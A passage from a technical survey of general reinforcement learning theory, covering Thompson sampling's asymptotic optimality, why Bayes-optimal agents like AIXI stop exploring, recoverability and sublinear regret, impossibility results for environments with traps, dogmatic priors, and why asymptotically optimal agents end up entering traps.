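*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the idea by dividing the models in the posterior into three groups. If the agent draws a model whose optimal policy is also good in the true environment, it does well. If it draws one that predicts more reward than is available, it follows that model's policy, earns less than predicted, and lowers the model's probability. If it draws one that predicts too little reward, following that model's policy may teach it nothing, because the true environment may behave exactly as predicted as long as the agent follows that policy. But when the agent draws a good model, it earns more than the models in the third group predicted. Bad models therefore lose probability over time. In random environments, however, bad luck can look like evidence against a good model, so Leike and colleagues use a different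 argument for the full proof.

First, the agent's posterior converges. Under the agent's own predictions, the expected probability of a model at the next step equals its current probability. A process with this property is called a martingale, and bounded martingales converge. The probability of the true environment also stays above zero. Therefore, a finite set of models eventually has nearly all the posterior weight, and these weights hardly change.

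Second, the surviving models agree about what the agent will observe if it continues with its own policy. The proof measures disagreement as the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same event. The average disagreement between a model and the posterior mixture goes to zero. The models may still disagree about what would happen if the agent did something else.

The third step extends the agreement from the agent's own policy to the optimal policy of every surviving model. Let *w* be the lowest probability that any surviving model has from then on. Thompson sampling draws any given surviving model twice in a row with a probability of at least *w*², and then follows that model's optimal policy until at least one full horizon has passed. If two models disagreed about the results of that optimal policy, they would therefore disagree about the results of the agent's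 own policy by at least *w*² times as much. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and each model is within 0.0005 of the mixture on the agent's own policy. Two models are then within 0.001 of each other on that policy, and within 0.1 on the optimal policy of every surviving model.

Finally, let β be small enough that the true environment and the sampled model differ by less than 3β on the value of each of these policies. Write π\* for the optimal policy in the true environment and π′ for the optimal policy in the sampled model. The proof then compares four values:

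value of π\* in the true environment < value of π\* in the sampled model + 3β ≤ value of π′ in the sampled model + 3β < value of π′ in the true environment + 6β.

The middle step holds because π′ is the best policy in the sampled model. A model that greatly overestimated the value of π′ would violate the last inequality, but such a model cannot keep its weight, because the agent follows π′ often enough to gather evidence against it. The gap is therefore below 6β with probability at least 1 − 6δ, where β and δ can be arbitrarily small if the agent has run long enough.

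Unlike the proof for UCRL2, this argument does not require that the agent can return to earlier states. If a model falsely predicts that *b* leads to a better state, taking *b* refutes the model, even if *b* leads to a trap. The agent then has a correct model and no gap.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it follows each sampled policy for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent can get a reward of 1/2 at every step, or take a detour that might lead to a reward of 1 but never does. There is always another model in which the detour starts to lead to that reward later, so the agent tries it infinitely often. After the first step of the detour, turning back would be best, but the agent keeps following the sampled policy. The gap is then at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. The detours become less and less likely, so the expected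 gap still goes to zero. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new model at every step could make an agent strongly optimal under strong assumptions about discounting, but it would be very inefficient.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over its posterior. It has no separate rule for exploration, and experiments only if it expects the information to bring more reward than the experiment loses. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known example. As *AIXIjs* (2017) defines it, AIXI considers all computable environments and uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

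Hutter conjectured that AIXI was also weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his result applies to every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments. For each such agent, there is an environment in which the gap is 1/2 at every step from some point on.

In the environment used for the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Exploring at step *t* leads through a run of states without reward, long enough to cover all but a fraction 1/*t* of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.99, an agent that explores at step 1,000 forgoes reward for 688 steps. If the agent explored infinitely often, its value at those steps would approach zero. A Bayesian agent eventually predicts the value of its own policy correctly, so its expected reward would approach zero too. But the agent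 never sees evidence against the true environment, so the probability it assigns to that environment never falls below the prior *w*. Staying put is worth 1/2 there, so the agent can always expect at least *w*/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent explores only finitely often. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". If the environment changes after the agent last explores, so that exploring would lead to a reward of 1 forever, the agent does not find out and continues to earn 1/2.

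Cohen and colleagues give a numerical example in their 2020 paper, using the family of environments with *up* and *down*. *Up* always gives a reward of 1/2, while *down* gives 0 before step *k* and 1 from then on. The agent starts at step 0 with γ = 0.9. It assigns probability 1/2 to *down* always giving 0, and 1/(2(*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)) to each finite *k*. The probability that *down* gives 1 from the start is therefore 1/4.

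If the agent always chooses *up*, its value is 0.5. If it tries *down* once at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of earning 1 forever. Otherwise, it loses the first step's reward and then earns 1/2 per step. The value of this policy is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore.

Now suppose it tries *down* at step 100 and earns nothing. This rules out every *k* up to 100 and raises the probability that *down* never pays to 102/103. Even if another test revealed every remaining change at once, its value would be at most

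(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is below 0.5, so the agent never tries *down* again. By the same calculation, a failed test at any step after step 8 ends exploration. If *k* is 101, *down* starts giving reward one step after the failed test at step 100, but the agent keeps choosing *up* and the gap stays at 1/2.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) attributes the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting reward before it has explored enough. In ergodic MDPs with finitely many states, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit, because the share of the horizon needed to explore everything then shrinks to zero. If the horizon is bounded, the agent can fail to be strongly optimal even in these MDPs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a bad prior can also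 keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

However, meeting the standard can mean losing a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with *n* + 1 arms in which the first arm gives almost 1, one unknown arm gives exactly 1, and the others give nothing. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the first arm gives 0.999. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first arm and loses one unit of reward. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

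According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, BayesExp must explore even when exploring is very likely, under its own posterior, to be extremely harmful or dangerous. But AIXI may decide that an experiment is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider that choice reasonable because they proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated under a mild condition on the environment.

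## When asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret

Regret counts the lasting damage from an agent's earlier mistakes, while asymptotic optimality ignores it. If the agent can always make up for its mistakes, this difference between the two standards disappears. Leike and colleagues use this to prove that an agent in a general environment has sublinear regret under three conditions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in mean.
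- The environment is recoverable, which means that earlier mistakes eventually make almost no difference to the value the agent can still achieve.
- The discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than *t*.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret whenever the other two conditions hold. The theorem does not bound how quickly the average regret per step falls.

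### What recoverability requires

Let π\* be the policy with the highest discounted value in the true environment. The environment is recoverable if

max over all policies π of |E[*V*\*(*h*ₜ) | π\*] − E[*V*\*(*h*ₜ) | π]| → 0 as *t* → ∞,

where *V*\*(*h*ₜ) is again the highest discounted value achievable from the history before step *t*. The formula compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has followed the worst possible policy until step *t* and acts optimally from then on.

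The difference has to go to zero, so late mistakes must do less harm than early ones. This is possible if the effective horizon grows, because a delay of fixed length then takes up a shrinking share of it. Leike and colleagues give the weights e^(−√*t*)/√*t* as an example. With these weights, 99% of the remaining weight lies in the next 940 steps at step 10,000 and in the next 9,200 steps at step one million.

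In one version of the running example, the agent leaves state 2 with probability 0.01 at each step. With the weights e^(−√*t*)/√*t*, being in state 2 instead of state 1 lowers the best achievable value by about 0.33 at step 10,000, 0.05 at step one million and 0.005 at step 100 million. This loss shrinks toward zero, so the environment is recoverable. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, the loss is about 0.50 at every step, so the same environment is not recoverable. A geometric horizon never grows, so an environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery to be recoverable under it.

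### The proof

For a run of *T* steps, the proof's benchmark is the policy that earns the most reward in those steps. Recoverability implies that the optimal value after the benchmark's history is eventually almost the same as after the agent's history. The agent comes close to this optimal value because it is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the benchmark cannot exceed it. From some step *t*₀ on, the benchmark's expected discounted value is therefore at most ε higher than the agent's, and the same *t*₀ works for every *T*.

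Regret is undiscounted, so the proof still has to convert discounted values into total rewards. It writes the difference in total reward from *t*₀ to *T* as a weighted sum of the differences in discounted value at each step. These new weights cannot be negative, because the discount weights never increase. If *H* is the effective horizon at step *T* for the same ε, the result is

*R*(*T*) ≤ *t*₀ + ε(*T* − *t*₀ + 1) + *H*(1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

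The first term accounts for the agent losing all reward before *t*₀, and the second for it losing ε per step afterwards. The third corrects for rewards after step *T*, which affect discounted value but not regret. When we divide by *T*, the first and third terms go to zero and the second approaches ε, which we can make as small as we like.

Suppose ε is 0.01, *t*₀ is 10,000 and the weights are e^(−√*t*)/√*t*. Over a million steps, the bound is about 29,300 units of reward, or 0.03 per step. But the theorem does not give *t*₀, which may be far larger than the number of steps in any real run, and it does not limit the damage before then.

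The converse is false. The bandit agent that pulls the wrong arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret but is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

### Without recoverability

An agent that enters the trap in the running example is asymptotically optimal, although its regret is linear. The environment is not recoverable, because the best achievable value is 1 after optimal behaviour and 0 after any history that contains *b*, no matter how late the two are compared. The proof fails here because it assumes that the agent and the benchmark end up with equally valuable histories.

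### Without the discount conditions

Leike and colleagues explain that the theorem can also fail if the discount function ignores or undervalues some of the rewards that regret counts. Suppose every even step has a weight of zero. In a bandit with one arm that gives 1 and another that gives 0, an agent can then pull the worse arm at every even step without lowering its discounted value, but its regret is *T*/2.

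Weights that rise and fall cause a similar problem. Suppose that in every pair of steps the agent can get a reward of either 0.2 at the odd step or 1 at the even step. If each even step has a tenth of the weight of the odd step before it, taking 0.2 is worth twice as much as waiting for 1. The agent that maximises discounted reward therefore loses 0.8 units of undiscounted reward in every pair.

If the horizon grows too quickly, an agent can behave badly for long periods and still be asymptotically optimal. Under the weights 1/(*t* log² *t*), starting from step 2, half of the remaining weight at step *t* is spread over roughly the next *t*² steps. Suppose a bandit agent pulls the worse arm only from step *N* to step 2*N*, for *N* = 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring *N* each time. By step 2*N*, at least half of its pulls have been wrong. But at step *N*, this stretch has only about 6% of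 the remaining weight when *N* = 65,536, and about 3% when *N* is 4.3 billion, the next value. The gap between the agent's value and the optimal value therefore goes to zero, so the agent is asymptotically optimal, but its average loss keeps returning to at least 1/2.

The theorem also excludes horizons that grow in proportion to *t*. Leike and colleagues argue that an agent might then repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of its horizon, each time adding regret equal to a constant fraction of its total so far. However, such exploration would also lower the agent's value by a fixed amount, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean can do this only with a probability that goes to zero. Hutter (2006) proved in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that if the discounted value of a reward sequence converges, its average reward converges too, as long as the horizon grows no faster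 than linearly. The theorem's condition may therefore be stricter than necessary.

### Short-sighted optimal policies

An agent that knows the environment perfectly can still have linear regret. Change the running example so that *a* gives 0.4 per step, while *b* gives 1 once and then moves the agent to the trap. With γ = 0.5, taking *b* immediately has a value of 0.5 and always taking *a* has a value of 0.4. The optimal discounted policy therefore takes *b* at the first step. After 1,000 steps, the agent has earned 1 unit of reward, 399 less than if it had always taken *a*. (Its regret is 399.6, because the best policy for exactly 1,000 steps takes *b* at the last one.)

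This agent has no optimality gap at any step and makes no error about the environment, so more data or better exploration would not keep it out of the trap. Short-sightedness can therefore lead an agent into a trap even when it has nothing left to learn.

In this example, any γ above 0.6 would make the agent choose *a*. But for every fixed γ below 1, there are similar traps with a longer delay. With γ = 0.99, an agent prefers earning 1 per step for 230 steps and then nothing to earning 0.9 per step forever. Over a million steps, this choice loses it almost 900,000 units of reward. Hutter points out that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

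Removing the discounting creates another problem. Hutter describes an agent that gets nothing until it first takes a certain action. If it does so at step *k*, it then receives (*k* − 1)/*k*. For any finite lifetime, it should wait until the last step. As the lifetime grows, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never acts and earns nothing. Increasing γ during the run doesn't work either, because the agent's later plans may then contradict its earlier ones. Fixing the weight of each step in advance avoids such contradictions, even if the horizon grows.

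A growing horizon can still be too short at the start. Under the weights e^(−√*t*)/√*t*, the first step carries about 39% of the total weight. If *a* gave 0.3 per step instead of 0.4, the agent would take *b* immediately, and its longer horizon later would not help.

Short-sightedness can also cause linear regret without a trap. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.4 per step in one region and could receive 1 per step in another, but travel between them in either direction takes ten steps without reward. With γ = 0.5, moving has a value of only about 0.001, so the agent stays. Its regret over 1,000 steps is 590, although it could have moved at any time. The recoverability condition also rules out this case, because it uses an absolute difference and is therefore violated whether a policy leaves the agent worse off or better off than π\* does.

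### Recoverability and communication

Recoverability requires only that the agent can regain the same level of value, whereas communication requires that it can reach every state. Unlike communication, recoverability also depends on the discount function. The table shows how this affects several of the examples.

| Environment | Communicating? | Recoverable with γ = 0.99? | Recoverable with a growing horizon? |
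|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running example | No | No | No |
| State 2 also gives 1 per step | No | Yes | Yes |
| State 2 releases the agent with probability 0.01 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-way move to a slightly better state | No | No | Yes |

According to Leike and colleagues, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the horizon grows without limit, even if the agent cannot fully observe the state. For finite MDPs with such a horizon, recoverability is therefore a weaker condition than weak communication. With geometric discounting, neither condition implies the other.

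### Earlier conditions and the speed of recovery

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, define an environment as recoverable for average reward if, after any possible history, some policy still achieves the same upper limit of average reward as the best policy from the start. For any countable class of such environments, they construct a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the optimum infinitely often but may fall far below it in between.

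They show with a family of environments that no agent can always prevent this. Action *a* always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, *b* never gives a reward. In each of the others, *b* gives 2 once the agent has taken *a* at least a certain number of times and has taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. The agent can always recover by repeating *b* for long enough. But after taking *a* 1,000 times, it needs 1,001 steps to test *b*, and if the test fails, its average reward has dropped to about 1/2. If *b* never gives a reward, an agent that keeps testing it will have such drops forever. If the agent stops testing, it misses the reward of 2 in some other environment.

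Ryabko and Hutter therefore add a condition on speed, called value-stability, which was also central to the 2006 paper *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*. Roughly, value-stability requires that after any *k* actions, the agent can still catch up with the optimal policy, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than *k*. For any countable class of value-stable environments, there is a single policy whose average reward converges to the optimum in every environment in the class. A finite MDP is value-stable if some policy visits every state infinitely often.

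The theorem of Leike and colleagues similarly requires that recovery take a vanishing share of the horizon, which is itself a vanishing share of the time elapsed. The environments in which *b* eventually gives 2 are not recoverable in this sense, because after a long run of *a*, the test takes longer than the horizon.

Ryabko and Hutter also prove a result for environments with traps. Under a modified speed condition, an agent can get the average reward that is still achievable after the worst history. In the running example this is 0, so the result guarantees nothing. If the trap gave 0.3 per step, the guarantee would be 0.3, although the agent could have earned 1.

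Stronger assumptions can give a rate of learning. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko for MDPs with infinitely many states. The result assumes recoverability and that similar states behave similarly. If *n* numbers describe a state, the regret is of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Ignoring constants, the regret over a million steps is about 32,000 for *n* = 1 and about 534,000 for *n* = 10.

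"Recoverability" has another meaning in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024), it means that a single deviation can reduce the expert's total reward by at most a fixed constant.

### Checking the conditions before deployment

Communication is easier to check than recoverability. A designer who knows all the states and possible transitions can check whether every state can be reached from every other, without knowing the rewards or exact probabilities. Checking recoverability directly requires the optimal value after every possible history, in the limit of an endless run. In a finite MDP with a growing horizon, it is enough that the optimal gain is the same from every state, but calculating the gain requires the rewards and transition probabilities.

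Checking either condition from experience alone is risky, because the agent may have to enter a state to find out whether it can leave. Both conditions often fail in the physical world. Hutter gives the example of losing an arm.

A designer can sometimes make errors recoverable by adding resets. Plaut and colleagues treat resets and communicating MDPs as two forms of the same assumption, that the agent can recover from any error. They argue that this assumption is hard to justify in high-stakes settings, where some errors are permanent.

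## Why no algorithm can guarantee low regret when traps exist

The online regret bounds in the earlier sections either assume that the agent can recover from its errors or exclude the loss it incurs after entering a trap. Without one of these restrictions, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and two environments with two states each are enough to prove this. Kosoy and the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* both give versions of the proof, which the thesis credits to a 2005 book by Hutter.

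### The two-environment argument

The first environment is the running example, where *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step and *b* leads to the trap. The second is a twin in which *a* and *b* have changed places. The argument has four premises:

- The algorithm has to do well in both environments.
- Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in.
- It has to take one of the two actions.
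- The wrong action costs it all future reward.

An algorithm chooses each action with a probability that depends only on the history. The history is empty at the start of both environments, so the algorithm picks *a* first with the same probability *p* in both. In the running example, it picks *b* with probability 1 − *p* and then loses *T* units of reward over *T* steps, so its expected regret is at least (1 − *p*)*T*. In the twin, picking *a* causes the same loss, so its expected regret is at least *pT*. These two bounds sum to *T*, so the expected regret is at least *T*/2 in at least one of the environments.

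The agent can do no better than choose at random with *p* = 1/2. Over a million steps, its expected regret is 500,000 in both environments, although its regret in any single run is either zero or a million. More computation does not help, because the agent starts with the same empty history in both environments and would do the same calculation. If only one of ten actions is safe, there are ten possible environments, and in at least one of them the agent picks the safe action with a probability of at most 1/10, so its expected regret there is at least 0.9*T*.

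The third premise seems to leave room for an agent that waits. Suppose a third action pays *v* per step and changes nothing. Waiting reveals nothing either, so an agent that waits for *k* steps and then guesses has an expected regret of

*k*(1 − *v*) + (*T* − *k*)/2.

Expected regret, averaged over the two environments, is smallest if the agent guesses at once or never guesses at all. Every algorithm therefore has expected regret of at least *T*/2 or (1 − *v*)*T*, whichever is smaller, in at least one of them. If waiting gives a reward of *v* = 0.9 per step, an agent that always waits never enters the trap, but its regret grows linearly with *T*. Over a million steps, it earns 100,000 units less than an agent that knows the safe action.

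In an ordinary bandit with the same rewards, the agent could guess once and then correct itself, so its expected regret would be 1/2 instead of *T*/2.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues present the same problem in a figure called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. They describe the same dilemma for any untried action, which the agent cannot neglect because it might lead to paradise but cannot risk because it might lead to disaster.

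The dilemma remains even when the agent knows a safe action. Suppose *a* always pays 1/2, while *b* leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. An agent that takes *a* for *k* steps and then tries *b* has a regret of *k*/2 if *b* leads to heaven and (*T* − *k*)/2 if it leads to hell. These sum to *T*/2 for every *k*, so the regret is at least *T*/4 in one of the two cases. UCRL2 acts on the optimistic assumption that *b* leads to heaven and eventually takes it. An agent that never takes *b* is safe, but its regret over a million steps is 500,000 if *b* leads to heaven.

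Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter use a similar construction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that Pareto optimality, a very weak standard, cannot separate good policies from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two different policies, Leike and Hutter take a history after which the policies choose different actions. They then build an environment that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 forever after one policy's choice and 0 forever after the other's. For each pair of policies, either one therefore does better than the other in at least one environment, so every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

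Any useful guarantee has to drop one of the premises. Plaut and colleagues group existing results by whether they assume that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or that it can get outside help.

### Objections to the argument

The two environments in this proof are about as simple as an environment can be, and they were not designed against any particular algorithm. Some other impossibility proofs do depend on contrived environments. The one that defeats every computable deterministic agent, for example, has to run a copy of the agent's own program. The agent's average regret over the two environments here is also at least *T*/2, so the worst case is not a rare exception. Expecting a less pessimistic result requires believing that one environment is more likely than the other. That may well be reasonable, but it means relying on a prior.

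A second objection is that warning signs usually precede a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, accept that an agent may sometimes notice "close calls", but consider it unrealistic for the agent to observe the exact probability of a catastrophe. Reliable signs would remove the second premise. Suppose the agent sees eleven independent signs before it acts, each pointing to the safe action with probability 0.9. If it follows the majority, it is wrong with probability about 0.0003, and its expected regret over a million steps is only about 300.

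This works only if the agent knows what the signs mean. If the class also contains environments in which the same signs point to the trap, the agent again has no guarantee of low regret. People can learn from other people's accidents that cracking ice is dangerous, but an agent with only its own experience may have to fall through the ice to find out.

An assumption about similarity can supply some of the missing knowledge. Plaut and colleagues (2024) assume "local generalization": the right action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They prove that, under this assumption alone, an algorithm that rarely asks its mentor for help is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. They also discuss a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues, which learns from sample runs whether a step is reversible. If one state always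 comes before another in those runs, the step from the first to the second is probably irreversible. The method has no regret guarantee, and some of the sample runs must include the irreversible step.

A third objection, that discounting limits the loss from an error, fails because the limit equals the most the agent could ever have earned. With γ = 0.99, both are 100 units. On Kosoy's scale, which multiplies discounted reward by 1 − γ, the wrong first action gives a regret of 1 for every γ. The agent's expected regret is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, however close γ is to 1.

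Discounting makes the loss small if the harm comes late, but only because it gives late rewards almost no weight, so a small discounted loss is no evidence that the agent is safe.

### Is reversibility a fair simplification?

The most practical objection is that most tasks allow recovery, so theorists can reasonably leave traps out. Recovery is possible in many games and simulations, and in any task that somebody can restart. Fruit and colleagues say that agents can commonly return to their starting state in practice. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that methods that rely on errors being recoverable have produced positive results, and that developers could train an agent entirely in a laboratory where nothing it does is permanent.

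They doubt that this is enough for agents with broad abilities. Such an agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not cover, where machine learning models often behave unpredictably. Kosoy makes a similar point about spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where a simulation may not reproduce every relevant detail of the physical world. A fatal mistake during learning is unacceptable in these applications, even if the theory assumes that the agent can be reset.

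The assumption can be dangerous even when it is only slightly wrong. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. An agent that tries every action is therefore in danger even in a mostly reversible environment where 99.9% of actions are harmless.

Whether it is fair to assume that there are no traps therefore depends on who controls the environment. In a simulator, the designer can make every error recoverable, and the theorems then give useful information about how fast an algorithm learns. In an open environment, nobody may know which actions are irreversible, and if any are, a regret bound that assumes there are none does not apply at all.

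### Averaging over a prior

The main alternative to a worst-case guarantee is Bayesian regret, the expected regret averaged over a prior. Suppose the prior gives the running example a probability of *w* and its twin 1 − *w*. If the agent picks *a* first with probability *p* and makes no later mistakes, its Bayesian regret is

*w*(1 − *p*)*T* + (1 − *w*)*pT*.

With prior odds of 50:50, the Bayesian regret is *T*/2 for every *p*, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. With odds of 99:1 in favour of the running example, the agent should always pick *a*, and its Bayesian regret falls to *T*/100. The table shows the result of picking *a* in a run of a million steps.

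| Odds that *a* is safe | Bayesian regret | Regret if *a* leads to the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99:1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 999:1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 999,999:1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

A more confident prior lowers the average but not the loss if the agent is wrong. The average also still grows linearly with *T* for any fixed odds. To bring it down to √*T*, the agent would have to give the twin a prior probability of no more than 1/√*T* before seeing any data. This is one in a thousand for a million steps, and one in ten thousand for a hundred million.

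A Bayesian bound implies a weaker worst-case bound. Kosoy notes that for a uniform prior over *N* hypotheses, the worst-case bound is *N* times the Bayesian one. When the probabilities are unequal, the bound for each environment is the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior probability. In the 99:1 example, the bound for the twin is 10,000/0.01 = 1,000,000, which is all the reward the agent could have earned.

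Even if an agent correctly estimates that each choice has only a 1% chance of leading to a trap, it may not be safe if it faces many such choices. After 69 independent choices, it is slightly more likely than not to have entered a trap.

An agent's average score also depends on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter describe a prior that gives 99.9% of its weight to an environment in which one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. Under this prior, a deterministic agent that starts with the action leading to heaven scores above 0.999 on average, and one that starts with the other action scores below 0.001. For any given deterministic agent, one can construct a prior of this kind in which the agent's first action leads to hell. The agent then scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with the other action scores close to 1.

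### How a bad prior can control an agent

A Bayes-optimal agent uses its prior to choose actions, and its performance is judged by that same prior. When an agent only predicts a sequence, its choice of prior has a limited effect. The Solomonoff prior, for example, depends on the choice of universal computer, but changing the computer alters the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, which also has to act, has no such guarantee. They construct a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent expects to go to hell if it ever departs from some chosen policy π.

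The construction starts with a prior that gives every environment in the class a positive probability. For each environment, it adds a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the new prior gives the copies a total weight of 1 − ε and the original mixture a weight of ε. Every environment still has a positive probability, so the prior does not rule out the true environment.

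Now compare the agent's options after any history in which it has followed π:

- If it continues with π, the copies and the originals predict the same rewards. The value of continuing is therefore at least the value *V* that the original prior would predict for π.
- If it deviates, the copies give it nothing. The originals can give it at most 1 per step, but they have a weight of only ε, so the value of deviating is at most ε.

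The agent follows π whenever *V* is greater than ε. It never gets evidence against the copies, because they differ from the originals only after a deviation. Their weight stays at 1 − ε however long the agent runs.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and π always pulls a bandit arm that pays 0.02 per step, while another arm pays 1. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from the first arm, it keeps pulling it and forgoes 98% of the available reward. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. The Bayes-optimal agent then does worse than one that guesses at random.

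The chosen policy π can be any computable deterministic policy, including a harmful one. If π takes *b* at the start of the running example, the agent has no evidence yet that this is a mistake. If ε is small enough, the agent expects to do better by following π than by deviating, so it takes *b* and enters the trap. Once its expected reward has fallen low enough, the prior no longer makes it follow π, but by then it cannot leave. An agent that follows π to avoid traps can therefore end up in one if π is a bad policy, though a good policy could protect it.

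Leike and Hutter also show that such a prior can make the agent's value arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment. With γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first 459 steps carry less than 1% of the weight. There are only finitely many histories of that length, so one can choose ε below the lowest value π has after any of them. The agent then copies π for 459 steps, and whatever it does later changes its value by less than 0.01.

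Two exceptions show what the result depends on. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at the prediction task because the threat of hell does not influence it, but it would ignore a real trap for the same reason. A Bayes-optimal agent can also avoid the problem if its prior covers only ergodic MDPs and its horizon grows without limit, but that prior excludes hell by again assuming reversibility.

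Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude by a rule, even if nobody would choose one. Leike and Hutter call the universal computers behind their constructions unnatural, but they do not know how to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 and failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require that the new computer can simulate a standard one with a short program, but for a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, seven extra bits are enough. Simulating the new computer on the standard one requires a description of π and ε, which is also short if the policy is simple. The test therefore excludes few dogmatic priors with simple policies, and its result depends on which computer one takes as standard.

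The theorem shows that Bayes-optimality provides no safety of its own, not that every prior is bad. Anyone who claims that a Bayes-optimal agent is safe therefore has to defend its prior. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not a very strong assumption for tasks that people can already do, since people have the knowledge. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm, because much of it is intuitive and hard to state formally. Plaut and colleagues (2024) add that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the true environment or a good approximation, and a feasible way to update that prior. A finite list of candidate environments meets both requirements in theory, but they consider such a list unrealistic in many applications.

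*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to correct for a bad prior. An agent that falsely believes every deviation leads to hell can then learn otherwise, because it will eventually deviate and see what happens. But if the belief is true, the same exploration sends the agent to hell.

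## Why asymptotically optimal agents enter traps

No algorithm can guarantee low regret when traps exist, but some agents are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. This standard only requires an agent that has entered a trap to do as well as any agent could from there. However, the agent must also make sure that the actions it has avoided don't lead to anything better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that an asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain "hidden treasure". The thesis summarizes the problem with a sentence suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

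Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this remark in a 2020 paper. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then under one assumption about the true environment, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either ends up destroyed or stops getting opportunities to destroy itself, in which case they call it "incapacitated".

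### What the theorem assumes

An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting into a recognisable situation where a fixed procedure would give the event some minimum chance of happening within a fixed number of steps. Formally, four things must exist for the agent's endless history:

- a decidable context τ, which is a set of finite histories whose members a program can recognise
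- a computable deterministic policy π_E
- a number of steps *k*
- a probability ε above 0

The context τ must occur infinitely often, and each time it occurs, at some history *h*ₜ,

P(*E* has happened within *k* steps | *h*ₜ, the agent follows π_E) > ε,

where *E* is the event and P is the probability in the true environment. If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible.

The assumption about the true environment is called No Heaven. It excludes environments in which the agent's expected reward can approach the maximum and stay there. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formal condition is

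lim sup *V*(*h*ₜ) < 1 with probability 1,

where *V*(*h*ₜ) is again the value of the agent's own policy, and lim sup is its upper limit as *t* grows. The agent may still get a reward of 1 infinitely often, provided that such rewards do not fill almost all of its effective horizon.

The "Heaven or Hell" example from the previous section meets both conditions. Action *a* always gives a reward of 1/2, and *b* leads to hell, where the reward is 0 forever. The agent can never receive more than 1/2 per step, so No Heaven holds. Until it takes *b*, it can enter hell in one step with certainty. The theorem therefore implies that a strongly optimal agent eventually takes *b*. In the original running example, *a* gives a reward of 1. This violates No Heaven, so the theorem does not apply.

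The table shows four agents that take *a* at the first two steps and afterwards take *b* with a probability that depends on the step *t*.

| Probability of taking *b* at step *t* | Chance of not having taken *b* after a million steps | After a billion steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/*t*² | 67% | 67% | 67% |
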